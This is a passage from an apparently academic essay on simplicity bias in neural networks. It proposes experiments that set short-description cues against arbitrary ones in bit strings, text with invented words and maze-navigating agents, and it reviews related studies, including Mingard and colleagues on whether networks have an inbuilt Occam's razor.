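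- Decodability, extractability and code length should be measured before the contest, using separate data for each cue. Measurements made afterwards may reflect what the network learned to use.
- Each experiment needs many random seeds. When two cues are nearly matched, chance can decide a single run. If each run were a coin flip, all ten of ten runs would agree only once in 512 experiments.
- Several architectures should take part, since transformers have particular difficulty with parity. A uniformly random rule on five bits has less than one chance in two billion of being parity, but Bhattamishra and colleagues found that LSTMs with random weights compute it far more often than that. An LSTM is therefore a better candidate for the second pair. If a network still cannot learn the parity of fifteen bits, the experimenter can use fewer. The parity of six bits is still almost three times as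 sensitive as the table.
- Conflict tests should cover both directions of disagreement, to expose a network that answers 1 only when both cues do.
- The positions of the bits should change between runs, because some architectures respond much more strongly to certain input directions, as the experiments with linear and circular cues showed.

### Text and agents

An experimenter can add to text a cue with a known minimum program length, which nobody can calculate for tone or truthfulness. For example, each passage could contain two invented words, one from each of two sets of 64. In the first set, a spelling rule, such as whether the word begins with a letter from A to M, determines the label. In the second, the experimenter randomly assigns 32 words to each label, and specifying that assignment takes about 61 bits.

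The two cues are otherwise closely matched. Each depends on one word, each word appears equally often, and a single threshold on a weighted count of words is enough to detect either cue. Replacing a random word is equally likely to remove either cue. If the network prefers short programs, it should follow the spelling rule. If it treats every invented word as a separate item, it has to memorise both sets and should have no consistent preference. The spelling rule may also be faster to learn, so the experimenter should measure each cue's learning time and, in some runs, give the slower cue extra training beforehand.

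Invented words matter because a pretrained model has already learned from real ones. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex cues by storing some of the structure they require in the weights. For natural cues, prequential code length remains the practical substitute for program length, though it cannot separate a cue's complexity from how quickly the model learns it.

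The same approach could work for agents. Suppose a maze contains objects of sixteen shapes, and an arbitrary list of eight shapes earns reward. During training, the rewarded objects are always red and the others green. In the conflict test, the agent chooses between a green object with a rewarded shape and a red object with an unrewarded one. "Seek red" needs one comparison, while the list takes about 14 bits to state. In a second version, only the rewarded shapes have a hole. The number of shapes and the frequency of each stay the same, but a short rule replaces the list. If agents rely on shape more in the second version, the shorter description may be the reason, provided that the new shapes are no easier to recognise and the agents do not learn the shape cue faster.

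Both objects in a test should be visible and equally far from the agent, and the agent should reliably reach one of them. Otherwise, poor vision or a preference for short routes could be mistaken for a preference between goals.

### Published attempts

No published study appears to have run either the contest between exclusive-or and majority or the one between parity and table. The closest experiments separate some of the measures but not others. In the marker and vote experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, the less sensitive cue won, but it also had the stronger signal. In the noisy-string experiment by Peters and colleagues, transformers favoured the less sensitive rule, which also correlated more strongly with single bits.

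Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, separated description length from the other measures more cleanly, but they trained networks on one rule at a time. Each rule took five bits as input. They wrote it as a list of 32 outputs and estimated its complexity with a standard compression method. The rule 0011 repeated eight times copies a single bit, and the rule 1001 repeated eight times tests whether two bits are equal. Both lists are highly repetitive, so they have short descriptions.

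Ten-layer networks trained on 16 of the 32 strings learned to copy the bit but generalised poorly on equality. The equality rule never appeared among 100 million networks with random weights. On parity, the trained networks did worse than guessing on new strings, as one would expect if they tend to give neighbouring strings the same answer. Networks trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit strings learned both equality and parity well.

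A short description was therefore not enough to make a rule easy to learn from few examples. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) suggests why such rules can be rare. Some outputs are much rarer than their short descriptions suggest. In many systems that turn inputs into outputs, these come from unusually simple inputs, which are scarce. Mingard and colleagues apply this to networks by treating the weights as the input, so a rule like equality may require unusually regular weights. Their comparison cannot show which other measure explains the difficulty, because equality is both nonlinear and twice as sensitive as copying a bit.
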